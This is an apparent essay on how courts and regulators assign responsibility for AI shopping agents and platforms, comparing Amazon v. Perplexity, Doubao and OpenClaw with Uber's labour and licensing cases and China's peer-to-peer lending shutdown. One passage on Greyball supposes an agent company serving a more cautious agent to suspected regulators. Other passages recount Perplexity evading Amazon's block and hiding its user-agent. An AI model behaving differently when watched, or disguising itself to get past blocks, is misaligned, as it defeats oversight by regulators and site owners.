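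Many platforms are also building their own agents. Tencent has the assistant Yuanbao and Alibaba has Qwen, and both companies refused to let Doubao operate their apps. Amazon has shopping agents too, and it has a large advertising business to protect. That business took in $19.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and EMARKETER expects $83.34 billion for the year. Brands pay to appear at the top of the page, and that placement is worth little to them if an agent goes straight to the cheapest product.

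It is hard to tell how much of the resistance is about security and how much is about competition. Tencent's WeChat works with Huawei, Xiaomi and other phone makers but not with ByteDance, which 虎嗅 attributes to ByteDance competing directly with Tencent. But these partnerships use a different method from ByteDance's Doubao. The phone's agent sends WeChat a request and WeChat decides how to handle it, so no outside software reads the screen. Tencent could therefore object to Doubao's method and still work with the phone makers. A better test would be whether Tencent offers ByteDance the same arrangement.

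Tencent and Alibaba have at least promised to cooperate in principle. In November they joined 18 other organisations in a voluntary pact on agents, and one of its eight commitments is to make different companies' systems work together (ChinaTechNews, *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact*, 2026). Three weeks earlier, most of the apps on Doubao's refusal list came from these two groups.

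Amazon blocks Meta's Muse while sending its own agent to other companies' sites. Since April 2025 it has tested Buy for Me, which lets customers order another brand's product in Amazon's app while Amazon's agent completes the purchase on the brand's website. In early 2026 several small retailers complained that Amazon had listed their products without asking. Amazon told them they could opt out by email, but it doesn't allow outside agents on its own site without its permission. Amazon could argue that its agent brings those retailers sales, and Meta could argue the same about Muse.

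### The companies' case for early release

One argument is that companies can learn how an agent behaves only by letting people use it. OpenAI released Operator as a "research preview" and said users' feedback would help it improve the agent. City News Service's *Doubao AI phone becomes unexpected hit in China* reported that Ni Fei, who runs ZTE's phone business, defended the Doubao phone by saying the industry had long lacked "subversive innovation".

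ByteDance learned from the first phone. It narrowed what the assistant could do within days and later wrote rules for app developers. But it could have expected Tencent to object before putting the phone in the hands of 30,000 customers. Tencent had reported Huawei to regulators in 2017 over a phone that used WeChat conversations to suggest restaurants, and in 2020 it blocked links from ByteDance's office app, according to Caixin's *In Depth* (2025).

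Some of the lessons also came from early users' locked accounts and interrupted payments, which Digital Watch's *Growing app restrictions hit ByteDance’s AI smartphone rollout* describes. ByteDance then applied SAEP to the first phone as well. Owners who were used to ordering taxis and meals through the assistant lost that function on 14 September 2026, nine months after many of them bought the phone for it.

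Agent companies also argue that users have a right to choose their tools. ByteDance said its assistant acted only on a user's explicit command. Perplexity argued in November 2025 that an assistant working for a user should have the same permissions as that user. Some Chinese legal scholars agree. Ge Jiangqiu of Fudan University argues that an agent does not need the app's permission as well as the user's, because the agent only helps the user act and the legal effects fall on the user. Zhai Wei, a competition-law scholar in Shanghai, argues that Chinese law already lets people move their data between apps, so an app's consent is not required. Both views appear in *豆包手机，先踩了一脚刹车* (闫, 2026).

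Amazon has replied that services buying from other businesses on a customer's behalf should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part. Pradeep Reddy Varakantham, a computer scientist at Singapore Management University, criticised ZTE in comments published by the university for granting such deep access without the app developers' consent, and asked who would answer for an agent's errors. He thinks agents and apps could coexist if agent companies paid for access and shared revenue.

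The argument from user choice is strongest when the agent handles only the user's own orders and data. A person who may compare prices on Taobao by hand can reasonably ask why software may not do it for them. The argument is weaker in a group chat, where one member's agent sends everyone's messages to a company's servers, and weaker still in a competitive game, where the other players expect a human opponent. ByteDance accepted the point about games within a week of the first launch.

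## Rulings on who is responsible for what a platform or agent does

Uber told courts that it only supplied an app and that independent drivers supplied the rides. Perplexity has similarly argued that it supplies a browser and that its users are the ones visiting Amazon to shop. If a court accepts this defence, the rules for taxi operators, employers or computer intruders apply to someone other than the company, usually someone with far less money. Courts have mostly decided such cases based on how much the company controlled, so a company that loses can change its product or its contracts and try the same defence again.

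### Uber as a transport company

In 2014 Elite Taxi, an association of Barcelona taxi drivers, sued Uber's Spanish company for unfair competition over UberPop, which matched passengers with private drivers who had no taxi licence. The Barcelona court asked the EU Court of Justice whether Uber provided an online service or a transport service. EU law lets online services operate across borders without prior authorisation, but leaves city transport to national governments. If Uber was an online service, it could challenge a licence requirement that a transport company would have to obey.

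In December 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that Uber provided a transport service. The judges accepted that connecting a passenger with a driver could in principle be a separate online service, but found that Uber's drivers would not have offered rides without the app and that Uber had "decisive influence" over the conditions of those rides. Uber set at least the maximum fare, collected the passenger's money before paying the driver, and could exclude drivers whose cars or conduct fell short.

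Two years later, the same court accepted this defence from Airbnb. It classed Airbnb as an online service because hosts set their own rents and had many other ways to find guests. France had never notified the European Commission of its licensing rules for estate agents, so it could not apply them to Airbnb.

The Elite Taxi ruling still stands. It confirmed that national and city governments could regulate Uber and left them to decide how, so it did not by itself make rides safer or fares fairer. A Spanish judge had already stopped UberPop in 2014. Uber later returned to Spain with licensed drivers, so the useful service survived there in a form that complied with the licensing rules.

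### Uber as an employer

Yaseen Aslam and other Uber drivers in London claimed the minimum wage and paid holiday. Uber's written terms described the company as a booking agent and each ride as a contract between driver and passenger. In February 2021, the UK Supreme Court held that the drivers were "workers", a British legal category between employees and the self-employed, and were entitled to the minimum wage and paid holiday.

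The judges gave little weight to Uber's terms, which the drivers had no power to negotiate, and looked at how the work was done. Uber fixed the fares, hid the destination until the driver picked up the passenger, and temporarily logged out drivers who turned down too many trips. Drivers with low ratings received warnings and could lose access to the app. Uber also kept passengers and drivers from exchanging contact details, so drivers could not build a clientele. In practice, a driver could earn more only by working longer hours.

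The drivers had first won in an employment tribunal in 2016, so Uber kept the disputed terms for more than four years after losing. In March 2021 it began treating over 70,000 British drivers as workers, but it guaranteed the minimum wage only from the moment a driver accepted a trip. The court had also counted time spent waiting with the app on. At the £8.91 hourly rate that applied from April 2021, a driver who waited three hours and drove for five would be guaranteed £44.55 under Uber's method and £71.28 under the court's.

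Deliveroo, a food-delivery company, won a related case at the same court in 2023. A union wanted to bargain on behalf of Deliveroo's riders, but the judges held that the riders were not in an employment relationship, mainly because they could send someone else to make a delivery. Deliveroo had rewritten its contracts to widen that right shortly before the first hearing.

### Presuming that workers are employees

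Some governments have tried to avoid arguing over each company's contracts by making the company prove that its workers are independent. California's Supreme Court adopted such a rule, the ABC test, in 2018, and a state law extended it from 2020. A worker is an employee unless the company proves all of the following:

- A: the worker is free from the company's control, under the contract and in fact
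- B: the work is outside the company's usual business
- C: the worker has an independently established business of the same kind

Under part B of California's ABC test, a worker can be an independent contractor only if the work is outside the hiring company's usual business. A plumber who mends a leak in a shop easily meets this condition because the shop does not sell plumbing. Uber argued that driving was outside its business because its business was technology. A San Francisco judge rejected the argument in August 2020 and ordered Uber and Lyft to treat their drivers as employees. The companies never had to comply, because a higher court put the order on hold and voters approved Proposition 22, an exemption for app-based drivers, that November.

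The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, takes a similar approach. When facts indicate that a platform directs and controls a worker, the law must presume that the worker is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. The European Commission had estimated that up to 5.5 million of the EU's 28 million platform workers might be misclassified. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, so it is too early to measure its effects. They may differ widely between countries, because national law and collective agreements help define what counts as control.

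Spanish law has presumed since August 2021 that food-delivery riders are employees. Deliveroo left the country that year. Glovo, a Barcelona company, kept using self-employed riders despite penalties and demands for unpaid contributions of well over €100 million. In December 2024 it announced that it would employ them, a day before its chief executive was due to testify in a criminal investigation. The timing suggests that the threat of criminal charges influenced Glovo more than the fines did.

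### Setting pay without settling status

New York City left ride-hailing drivers as contractors and regulated their pay directly. From February 2019, its Taxi and Limousine Commission required large apps to pay enough per trip for drivers to earn about $17.22 an hour after expenses. The minimum for each trip was 63.1 cents a mile plus 28.7 cents a minute, with the total divided by the share of working time that drivers spent with a passenger, initially 58%. A trip of 7.5 miles and 30 minutes paid at least $23. If drivers had spent only half their working time with a passenger, that minimum would have been about $26.70.

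Dividing by this share made the companies pay indirectly for waiting time, which Uber did not do in Britain. It also gave them a reason to have fewer drivers waiting. In 2019 Uber and Lyft stopped accepting most new drivers in the city and began locking existing ones out of the app when demand was low. Drivers who could log in were guaranteed a higher rate, but some drivers could no longer work when they wanted. In 2025 the commission voted to restrict the lockouts.

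The city found a similar trade-off after it began enforcing a minimum rate for restaurant-delivery workers in December 2023. According to its figures, average earnings rose from about $12 an hour in early 2023 to about $19 a year later. Apps responded by limiting how many people could work at once, and some asked for a tip only after checkout, which reduced tips.

The New York rules did better on the four tests than the status rulings did. The rules raised pay and have lasted, and the services still operate. Companies mostly complied with the pay rate but weakened its purpose by locking drivers out, since a locked-out driver earns nothing. The city did not first have to prove that Uber was an employer, so Uber could not escape the rule by loosening its control over drivers. A government could likewise impose a duty on an agent service without deciding whether the company or the user is "really"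 acting.

### How Comet shops on Amazon

Amazon v. Perplexity required a court to decide who was acting. Perplexity's Comet is a web browser that runs on the user's own computer and has an optional AI agent called the Assistant. When a logged-in customer asks the Assistant to find a phone charger on Amazon, it takes a screenshot of the page and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which send back an instruction, such as to click on the search box. The browser carries out the instruction, so Amazon receives the click from the customer's computer.

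Perplexity's servers control much of what its Assistant does but do not contact Amazon. PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* reports that Amazon's expert conceded there were "no direct requests from Perplexity hosts to Amazon.com". Perplexity also told the appeals court that the Assistant could not log in by itself and needed the user's further approval to make a purchase.

Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products could not enter the store. According to the complaint quoted in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got round it. In a letter that October, Amazon (2025) demanded that Perplexity stop disguising Comet as Chrome and identify its agents. A browser identifies itself to a website with a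 line of text called a user-agent string. Perplexity had chosen not to send one that would have revealed the Assistant and let Amazon block it.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the CFAA and a similar California law. Under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year. Perplexity replied publicly that Amazon did not believe in a customer's right "to have an assistant or an employee acting on your behalf", the trade publication Customer Experience Dive reported. In court, Perplexity compared the Assistant to the browser function that fills in a saved address, according to the *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) from the US law firm ZwillGen.

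### The injunction and its reversal

On 9 March 2026 the trial judge, Maxine Chesney, granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. Chesney found that Amazon would probably win, because Perplexity had the customers' permission to use their accounts but not Amazon's. The order barred Perplexity's agents from the password-protected parts of Amazon's site and required Perplexity to destroy the data it had collected there. Perplexity had warned that an injunction could make it lose its "first-mover advantage" in AI-assisted shopping, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*.

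The order never took effect because the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, paused it just before it was due to start, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). At the later hearing, the judges were unsure which analogy to use. Judge Eric Tung said much of the case depended on finding the right one, and suggested that the user might be giving Perplexity a key that it then used to enter Amazon's computers. Judge John Hinderaker asked whether an AI agent ever has intent, Stockopedia reported.

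On 4 August the panel lifted the injunction. It relied on the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in Van Buren v. United States, which defined access as entering a computer system or part of one. The CFAA punishes "whoever" does this without authorisation, which means a person or company. The judges wrote that the Assistant was "a tool, not a person", so either the user or Perplexity must have entered Amazon's system. They concluded that it was the user, whose browser communicated with Amazon. Perplexity did not enter the system merely by receiving screenshots and sending back instructions.

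The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. The CFAA is a criminal law as well as a basis for private suits. On Amazon's reading, customers who used the Assistant could have been helping to commit a crime, and the judges doubted that Congress wanted that.

The court also found little evidence that Amazon needed urgent protection. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) reports that Amazon complained of a worse shopping experience, but the court thought customers would blame the Assistant they had chosen. The court also saw limited evidence of a cybersecurity risk, and said an injunction would reduce consumer choice and hold back a new technology.

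### Why Power Ventures lost and Perplexity won

An earlier Ninth Circuit decision, Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016), supported Chesney's view. Power Ventures ran a website that gathered a person's accounts on several social networks in one place. Users gave it access to their Facebook accounts, and it ran a promotion that sent messages to their friends through Facebook. Facebook told the company to stop and blocked its internet address, but Power Ventures switched to other addresses. The court held that Power Ventures violated the CFAA by continuing to access Facebook after being told to stop, even though users had given it permission.

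The judges in that case imagined someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe-deposit box and arrives at the bank with a shotgun. The bank may throw the visitor out, even if the friend gave permission. The comparison fits Amazon's complaint well, because there too Amazon objected explicitly and Perplexity bypassed a block.

The August panel distinguished the cases by who accessed the system. Power Ventures' own systems caused messages to go out on Facebook, and the 2016 court assumed that the company was accessing Facebook's computers and spent most of its analysis on authorisation. In Perplexity's case, the panel never reached authorisation because it had already decided that someone other than Perplexity was accessing the system. The 2016 precedent still stands, so an agent company whose servers contact a site directly could lose even if every user has agreed.

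Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), another law firm's analysis, advises developers that an agent is less likely to raise CFAA concerns if the user's device contacts the site. Developers could respond by redesigning their agents much as Deliveroo redesigned its contracts. OpenAI's Operator, for example, worked in a browser on OpenAI's own servers. Moving the browser to the user's computer could reduce the legal risk, but the shop would still receive automated visits it had not agreed to.

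### What the court did not decide

The judges wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They left open whether a more autonomous agent, or a developer with more control over it, would change the result. They also did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions under other laws, such as tort law, which covers civil wrongs. In a footnote, they preserved Amazon's right to set terms of service for its users. Because the appeal concerned only a preliminary injunction, the judges were predicting the outcome of the case from an early record.

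The digital-rights group EFF, whose description of Comet the court called the clearest, welcomed the ruling and argued that large companies often use the CFAA to bully smaller ones that build useful tools. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the lawyer McCarthy (2026) also preferred the ruling to Chesney's decision but warned that Perplexity might still lose on other grounds.

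In a comment published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman recalled a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster beat RMG, a company whose software helped brokers buy up scarce tickets. As Goldman understood it, the brokers ran the software themselves, but RMG relayed their requests through many internet addresses to avoid blocks. If a software company can become responsible by helping its customers that much, courts will have to examine closely how each agent works. Goldman expects inconsistent rulings and high legal costs.

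### Amazon's best arguments

In August, Amazon asked the court to rehear the case before 11 judges. According to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, Amazon gave the example of a user who types only "order paper towels". Perplexity's software then picks Amazon, uses the user's stored login and clicks through the account pages. Amazon argued that such a user never chose to visit its store, so it made no sense to hold that the user, rather than Perplexity, had accessed it.

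One reply, based on the panel's reasoning, is that the user chose the browser, logged in to Amazon at some point and asked for a purchase, and that the request still came from the user's computer. But this explains how the request reached Amazon better than it explains the decision to go there. The EU judges who examined Uber's "decisive influence" might well have concluded that a company that picks the shop, the product and the clicks controls the service. Amazon's example is much weaker when the user asks for a particular item from Amazon, and it is unclear how often users let the agent choose the shop.

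Amazon also argued that the appeals court should have deferred to Chesney's findings of fact, according to MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026). A software trade group agreed that the panel had failed to credit evidence of Perplexity's control. Its brief complained of "profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator is responsible for what the agent does, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). But the panel had found that Chesney misunderstood what "access" means, which is a question of law, and appeals courts owe trial judges no deference on such questions.

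Amazon also makes a broader safety argument that a website's owner is best placed to guard against destructive agents but cannot do so without recognising them. Perplexity's refusal to identify the Assistant makes this the hardest of Amazon's complaints to dismiss, even though Amazon also has advertising revenue to protect. The problem is that Amazon relies on a criminal law to address it. Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026) describes a brief which warned that Amazon's reading of the law would deter journalists and researchers who use automated tools to study websites in the public interest. A rule requiring agents to identify themselves would address Amazon's complaint without treating the use of an unidentified agent as hacking.

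### From hacking law to contract law

The Ninth Circuit refused the rehearing on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). If Amazon can show that those servers were more involved in its store than the judges believed, that would undermine the ruling's main factual basis.

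Constantin reports that Amazon now relies more on contract law than on hacking law. LinkedIn's dispute with hiQ, a data company that collected public LinkedIn profiles, suggests this can work. The Ninth Circuit held in 2022 that hiQ had probably not broken the CFAA by doing so. The trial court then found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent injunction. But hiQ had itself accepted LinkedIn's terms, while Amazon's clearest contract is with its customers. Amazon would therefore have to show that Perplexity was also bound by its terms or was wrongly causing customers to break them.

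Suing or suspending those customers would be legally simpler but commercially awkward. The August ruling makes this option more prominent because it identifies the customer as the person who enters the store. The British court in the Uber drivers' case did roughly the opposite, moving responsibility from individuals to the company that controlled their work.

Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon from Muse, and when Meta declined, it began blocking the agent on 20 September without waiting for a judgment on the new claims. Amazon says Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at the launch that Muse could use such details from secure storage without seeing them. Perplexity's victory is of limited use to other agent companies because the court held that Perplexity had probably not broken two hacking laws, but did not order Amazon to let any agent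 in.

### The UK's answer for businesses that use agents

On the same day as Chesney's injunction, the UK's consumer and competition regulator, the CMA, published *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026). Under the guidance, a business is as responsible for what its AI agent does as for what an employee does, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. If an agent wrongly refuses a refund, the shop cannot send the customer to the software's maker. A business that breaks consumer law may have to pay compensation and a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

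The CMA advises businesses to test their agents before release, have people check the agents' decisions regularly, and correct problems quickly. It also advises them to tell customers they are dealing with AI if that might affect the customers' decisions. The guidance explains law that already applies to agents, so businesses have no legal gap to exploit while they wait for new rules.

In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger because the airline's website chatbot had wrongly told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument, which was in effect that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

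The UK guidance, which covers what a business owes its customers, holds the company responsible. The Ninth Circuit's ruling does not, but it addresses a different question, which is who counts as entering a website's computers under a law against hacking. Both treat the agent as something a person or company uses, with no responsibility of its own.

A company could win a dispute over who "accessed" a website and still be liable to consumers for what its agent tells them. One of the CMA's examples is a service whose agent asks customers what they want and recommends the cheapest matching deals. The results must be accurate, and the service must make clear how much of the market it searched and any links it has with suppliers. If Perplexity offered such a service in Britain and the Assistant misled shoppers about prices, the company could be liable to them under consumer law, regardless of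 whether Perplexity or the shopper had "accessed" Amazon.

The guidance does not cover the reverse case, in which a consumer's agent misleads a shop, for instance by entering a false date of birth to get a discount. It does not apply because the consumer is not a business and the shop is not the consumer's customer. If the shop sued over the lost revenue, a court would have to decide whether the consumer or the agent's maker was responsible. The Ninth Circuit expressly left such claims open.

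## Bans, licence refusals and shutdowns

A government that objects to a service can ban it, refuse the company a licence or close the whole industry without waiting for a court to decide who is responsible for the service. The Netherlands stopped Uber's UberPop service this way, and China ended peer-to-peer lending. But London refused Uber a licence twice and Uber kept operating throughout. In Portland, Oregon, Uber hid from inspectors and had legal status within months.

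### How the Netherlands stopped UberPop

Uber launched UberPop, its service with unlicensed drivers, in Amsterdam in July 2014. Dutch law required taxi drivers to pass an exam and to have a dedicated car with a blue number plate and an on-board computer that logged trips and driving hours. On 11 November the transport inspectorate ordered Uber to stop or pay €10,000 for each further violation, up to a total of €100,000. Uber argued that UberPop was a form of carpooling. A judge disagreed in December and left the order in force, according to a minister's letter in *Taxibeleid* (2015), a series of papers from the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house.

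Uber carried on and had incurred the penalty six times by late February, according to *Vragen van het lid Bashir (SP) aan de Staatssecretaris* (Bashir and Mansveld, 2015), a written exchange between an MP and the minister, Wilma Mansveld. Fourteen operations against illegal taxis in six months had caught only ten UberPop drivers. The inspectorate had about 20 full-time staff for all taxis and buses. Bashir asked why ordinary taxi drivers could recognise UberPop cars and box them in when inspectors could not. Mansveld replied that inspectors had to gather evidence carefully.

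The penalty was also too small. Prosecutors later calculated that Uber had made €309,409 from UberPop after costs, about three times the maximum penalty under the order.

Individuals as well as Uber faced criminal penalties. Drivers risked a fine of up to €4,200 and a criminal record, according to a letter to the Tweede Kamer (2015). Uber paid its drivers' fines but could not spare them a criminal record. Officials raided its Amsterdam headquarters in March 2015, and Uber ended the service in November. The Public Prosecution Service's *Uber pays more than 2.3 million for violating Taxi Act* (2019) reports that Uber eventually gave up the €309,409 and paid €2,025,000 in fines. The person responsible for the Dutch launch did 90 hours of community service.

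Uber also failed to get the law changed to allow UberPop. *Institutional entrepreneurship in the platform economy* (Pelzer, Frenken and Boon, 2019) describes a campaign much like Uber's American ones, with a petition that more than 16,000 people signed. In May 2015 the government dropped the rules on taximeters and printed receipts but kept those requiring a dedicated car and an on-board computer, which UberPop's drivers did not have. Parliament then voted to let cities run trials without the usual rules, but by early 2019 no municipality had set one up for UberPop.

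Pelzer and colleagues think Uber might have been allowed into the negotiations if it had suspended UberPop after the December ruling. Their account also suggests that the ban stayed in place for reasons unrelated to its merits. The government had recently spent heavily on subsidies for the on-board computers. In early 2015 licensed drivers chased and threatened UberPop drivers, and officials wanted to avoid a repeat of Amsterdam's earlier taxi riots.

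After Uber ended UberPop, passengers could still use the app but no longer had its cheapest rides. Two months earlier, Uber had announced UberX, which used licensed drivers and cost considerably less than its existing luxury service. Prosecutors saw no further violations. The ban therefore ended unlicensed driving through Uber, but that does not prove passengers were safer.

### How London used an expiring licence

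Uber had held a London licence since 2012. Under a 1998 law, the city's transport authority, TfL, must license a private-hire company it considers "fit and proper", but it can set conditions and a term of up to five years. In September 2017 TfL refused to renew Uber's licence. According to *The Queen on the Application of UCG v Westminster Magistrates’ Court* (Burnett and Supperstone, 2019), it did so on the grounds that Uber had misled TfL about how it took bookings, had shown a lack of responsibility over public safety, and had a program called Greyball that could help it evade regulators.

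Uber disputed these complaints at first, but by the time its appeal came to court in June 2018, it accepted that the refusal had been justified and argued that it had since changed. ITPro's *Uber granted a 15-month licence to operate in London* lists a 24-hour telephone line, a better process for reporting crimes and limits on drivers' hours among the changes. The magistrate granted a 15-month licence on condition that Uber maintain an independent check on its compliance.

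A flaw in Uber's app later let people put their own photo on another driver's account, so passengers who checked the photo saw the face of the person driving. Westminster Magistrates' Court (2020) found that 24 people had made 14,788 trips this way. Uber gave TfL the impression that the flaw was fixed while Uber was still investigating it, and one of Uber's audits missed 13 of the drivers. TfL refused the licence again in November 2019. Ten months later, a second magistrate decided that Uber had mishandled the fraud but had not tried to hide it, and granted it an 18-month licence.

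By then, Uber's recorded breaches of its licence rules had fallen from 55 in the third quarter of 2018 to four in the second quarter of 2020. The second refusal cannot explain the whole fall, because Uber had started a programme to eliminate breaches nine months before it, and London spent much of that last quarter in lockdown, when far fewer people were taking rides. The chair of Uber's London company provided better evidence of TfL's influence by conceding in court that a critical review TfL had commissioned sped up the improvements.

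Passengers did not lose the service, because Uber could keep operating during its appeals, as Business Travel News Europe reported. TaxiPoint's *Uber secures new TfL London operator’s licence until March 2027* (2024) reports that Uber has since won longer licences, the latest for 30 months. TfL's power came more from the earlier short licences than from the threat of an immediate shutdown, because Uber had to return every year or two and prove that it had improved.

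### How Uber hid from inspectors in Portland

Uber began operating in Portland in December 2014 without the city's approval. To catch a driver, an inspector usually had to order a ride. Uber's Greyball program let the company identify suspected officials and show them that no cars were available. The New York Times revealed the program in March 2017 and reported that Uber looked for signs such as frequent use of the app near government offices or a payment card linked to a police credit union.

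Between 5 and 19 December 2014, Uber blocked 17 accounts in Portland and refused 29 ride requests, 26 of them from a single account, according to the Portland Mercury. Sixteen of the accounts belonged to government officials, Fortune (2017) reported. A city has few inspectors, so Uber could hinder enforcement by blocking a handful of people.

Uber then agreed to leave Portland while the city wrote new rules, and it returned legally about four months later, in April 2015. Portland didn't learn about Greyball until two years after that. Engadget's *Portland finds Uber used 'Greyball' to evade 16 authorities* (2017) reports that the city imposed no penalty because it found no evidence that Uber was still using the program there. Uber had also used Greyball in Boston, Las Vegas and Paris.

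Dutch prosecutors had found better evidence than inspectors could gather on the street. Every UberPop fare went through one company's bank account, according to the Openbaar Ministerie's statement of facts, *Feitenrelaas Uber*. An agent company could copy Greyball by giving a more cautious version of its agent to accounts it suspects belong to regulators. Payment records and server logs would be harder to fake than the agent's behaviour in a test, but a regulator needs the legal power to demand them.

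### How China closed peer-to-peer lending

Peer-to-peer lending platforms match savers with borrowers online, without a bank in between. China's first platform opened in 2007, but China did not issue national rules until August 2016. By then one platform, Ezubao, had taken more than 50 billion yuan from about 900,000 people, mostly for fake investment projects.

The 2016 rules barred platforms from pooling savers' money or guaranteeing returns, and required each platform to register with its local financial authority. The authorities kept postponing registration while pressing platforms to shrink or close, and in late 2019 they offered the remaining platforms a chance to become small-loan companies. In November 2020 the banking regulator announced that the number of platforms had fallen from a peak of about 5,000 to zero.

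The closure has lasted. Borrowers could turn to online lenders that used banks' money, but savers did much worse. Guo Shuqing, then China's chief banking regulator, said in August 2020 that platforms still owed them more than 800 billion yuan, or about $115 billion. The closure probably added to these losses, although many of the loans were already bad or had never existed. A platform that repays old savers with new savers' money fails once the new money stops, and borrowers have less reason to repay a platform they expect to disappear.

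### Why some bans held

| Case | Legal power | Launch to official action | What happened next | What users lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UberPop, Netherlands | Penalty order, then criminal law | About 4 months | Service ended 12 months later | The cheapest rides |
| Uber, London | Refusal to renew a licence | Over 5 years | Service continued under shorter licences | Nothing |
| Uber, Portland | City taxi rules | Days | Service left, then returned legally | About 4 months of rides |
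| Peer-to-peer lending, China | National rules and withheld registration | 9 years | Last platforms closed 4 years later | Savings |

Acting early limits what users can lose, as China's delay shows most clearly, but it does not ensure that a ban will hold. Portland objected to Uber within days but legalised it within months. A court injunction also failed to stop Uber in Philadelphia, a case Hughes contrasts with the Dutch one.

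Licensing seems to have helped regulators mainly by putting the burden of proof on the company. In London, Uber had to prove that it was fit to operate, whereas Dutch inspectors had to prove violations one driver at a time. Without a licence to withdraw, the Dutch authorities needed the threat of criminal records. The Dutch taxi law was also national, so Uber could not ask a higher level of government to override it, as it could in many American cities.

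A substitute makes a ban easier for both the company and its customers to accept. Uber, for example, could give up UberPop and keep its Dutch business. Four cases are too few to show how much each of these conditions matters, especially since the Netherlands had several of them at once.

Some of them would apply to a ban on Muse. Meta runs it as a central service and keeps records, so violations would be easier to detect than unlicensed drivers were. Users would lose convenience and perhaps some unfinished orders, but not their savings. A government could even allow an equivalent of UberX by forbidding agents from using a shop's ordinary pages without the shop's consent, but letting them buy through a checkout that the shop provides. However, Muse already has millions of users, so it is too late to act before it becomes popular.

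### China's limits on OpenClaw

In March 2026, about four months after the first release of OpenClaw, a free agent that users run themselves, Chinese government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices warning them not to install it on office devices. The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026), a Bloomberg report based on anonymous sources, says the restrictions varied. Some employees could not install it even on personal phones that used the company's network, and one source said the ban extended to the families of military personnel. Other notices required only prior approval. Some recipients had to report existing installations for a security check and possible removal.

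Official security guidelines told other users not to run OpenClaw from an administrator account, or switch off its activity logs, or install add-ons that require passwords. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* reports that they also warned that connecting the agent to messaging apps could give it too much power to read, change and delete files. Users who disconnected those apps would lose their usual way of giving the agent instructions.

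Meanwhile, local governments were promoting the software. Shenzhen, Wuxi and other cities offered subsidies worth millions of yuan to startups building on it. Tencent and Alibaba released versions that users could set up with one click. A few days after the notices, *'Raise a lobster'* (Gordon, 2026) described people queuing to have it installed on their laptops, and in April China Briefing's *China Agentic AI OpenClaw Boom* (2026) was still reporting a surge. The notices did not end public enthusiasm, but they were aimed at state employees, and it is unclear how many of these employees removed the software.

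### Similar restrictions elsewhere

Other workplace bans reflect the rivalry between China and the United States. In July 2026 Beijing called Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a security back door, according to Constantin's *China and the US now warn against each other's AI* (2026). Alibaba barred its employees from using Claude Code from 10 July, according to The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026). In October a US order barred civilian federal agencies from buying or using products from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Officials feared sensitive data could reach Beijing, according to Stan's *US orders civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek from their systems* (2026). The order covers DeepSeek's products in general, not agents in particular.

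An employer can enforce such a rule because it controls the computers and can usually offer its staff another tool. But the rule does not protect people whose agents forward their tax records from a home laptop.

Data protection authorities can protect people at home too, and their best-known bans so far concern chatbots. In March 2023 Italy's authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after explaining more clearly how it used data, giving people a way to object to the use of their data for training, and adding an age check. As in London, the company changed its conduct in order to keep operating. The same power could apply to an agent that reads its users' messages, but only if there is a company to which the authority can address an order.

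### Banning software that has no operator

No single company runs OpenClaw, because users run their own copies. If a government forbade its creator to distribute it, existing copies would keep working and other people could publish new ones. The injunction against Perplexity, by contrast, named one company and one website. A government could make it illegal to use OpenClaw, but it would then have to find the users one by one. Dutch inspectors had to do the same with UberPop drivers, but they could find them by ordering rides.

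A regulator could instead put pressure on businesses that users depend on. An agent needs an AI model, and many people use one that runs on its developer's servers, where the developer can withdraw it quickly. *Cybersecurity Experts Are Baffled by Trump’s Ban of Anthropic’s New AI Models* (2026) reports that in June 2026 US officials ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two models, one of which it had launched three days earlier. Anthropic switched both off for all users to comply. Withdrawing a model in this way would stop any agent that relied on it, along with every other product that used it. OpenClaw users could then connect a different model, including one they had downloaded and could run without any provider.

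Payment firms can block only the purchases they can recognise. Since 2006, US law has required them to block payments to illegal gambling sites, which they can identify by the merchant receiving the money. They can't identify an agent's train ticket purchase this way, because the same rail company also sells tickets to people. If the agent types the user's card number into the ordinary payment page, the bank may see nothing unusual.

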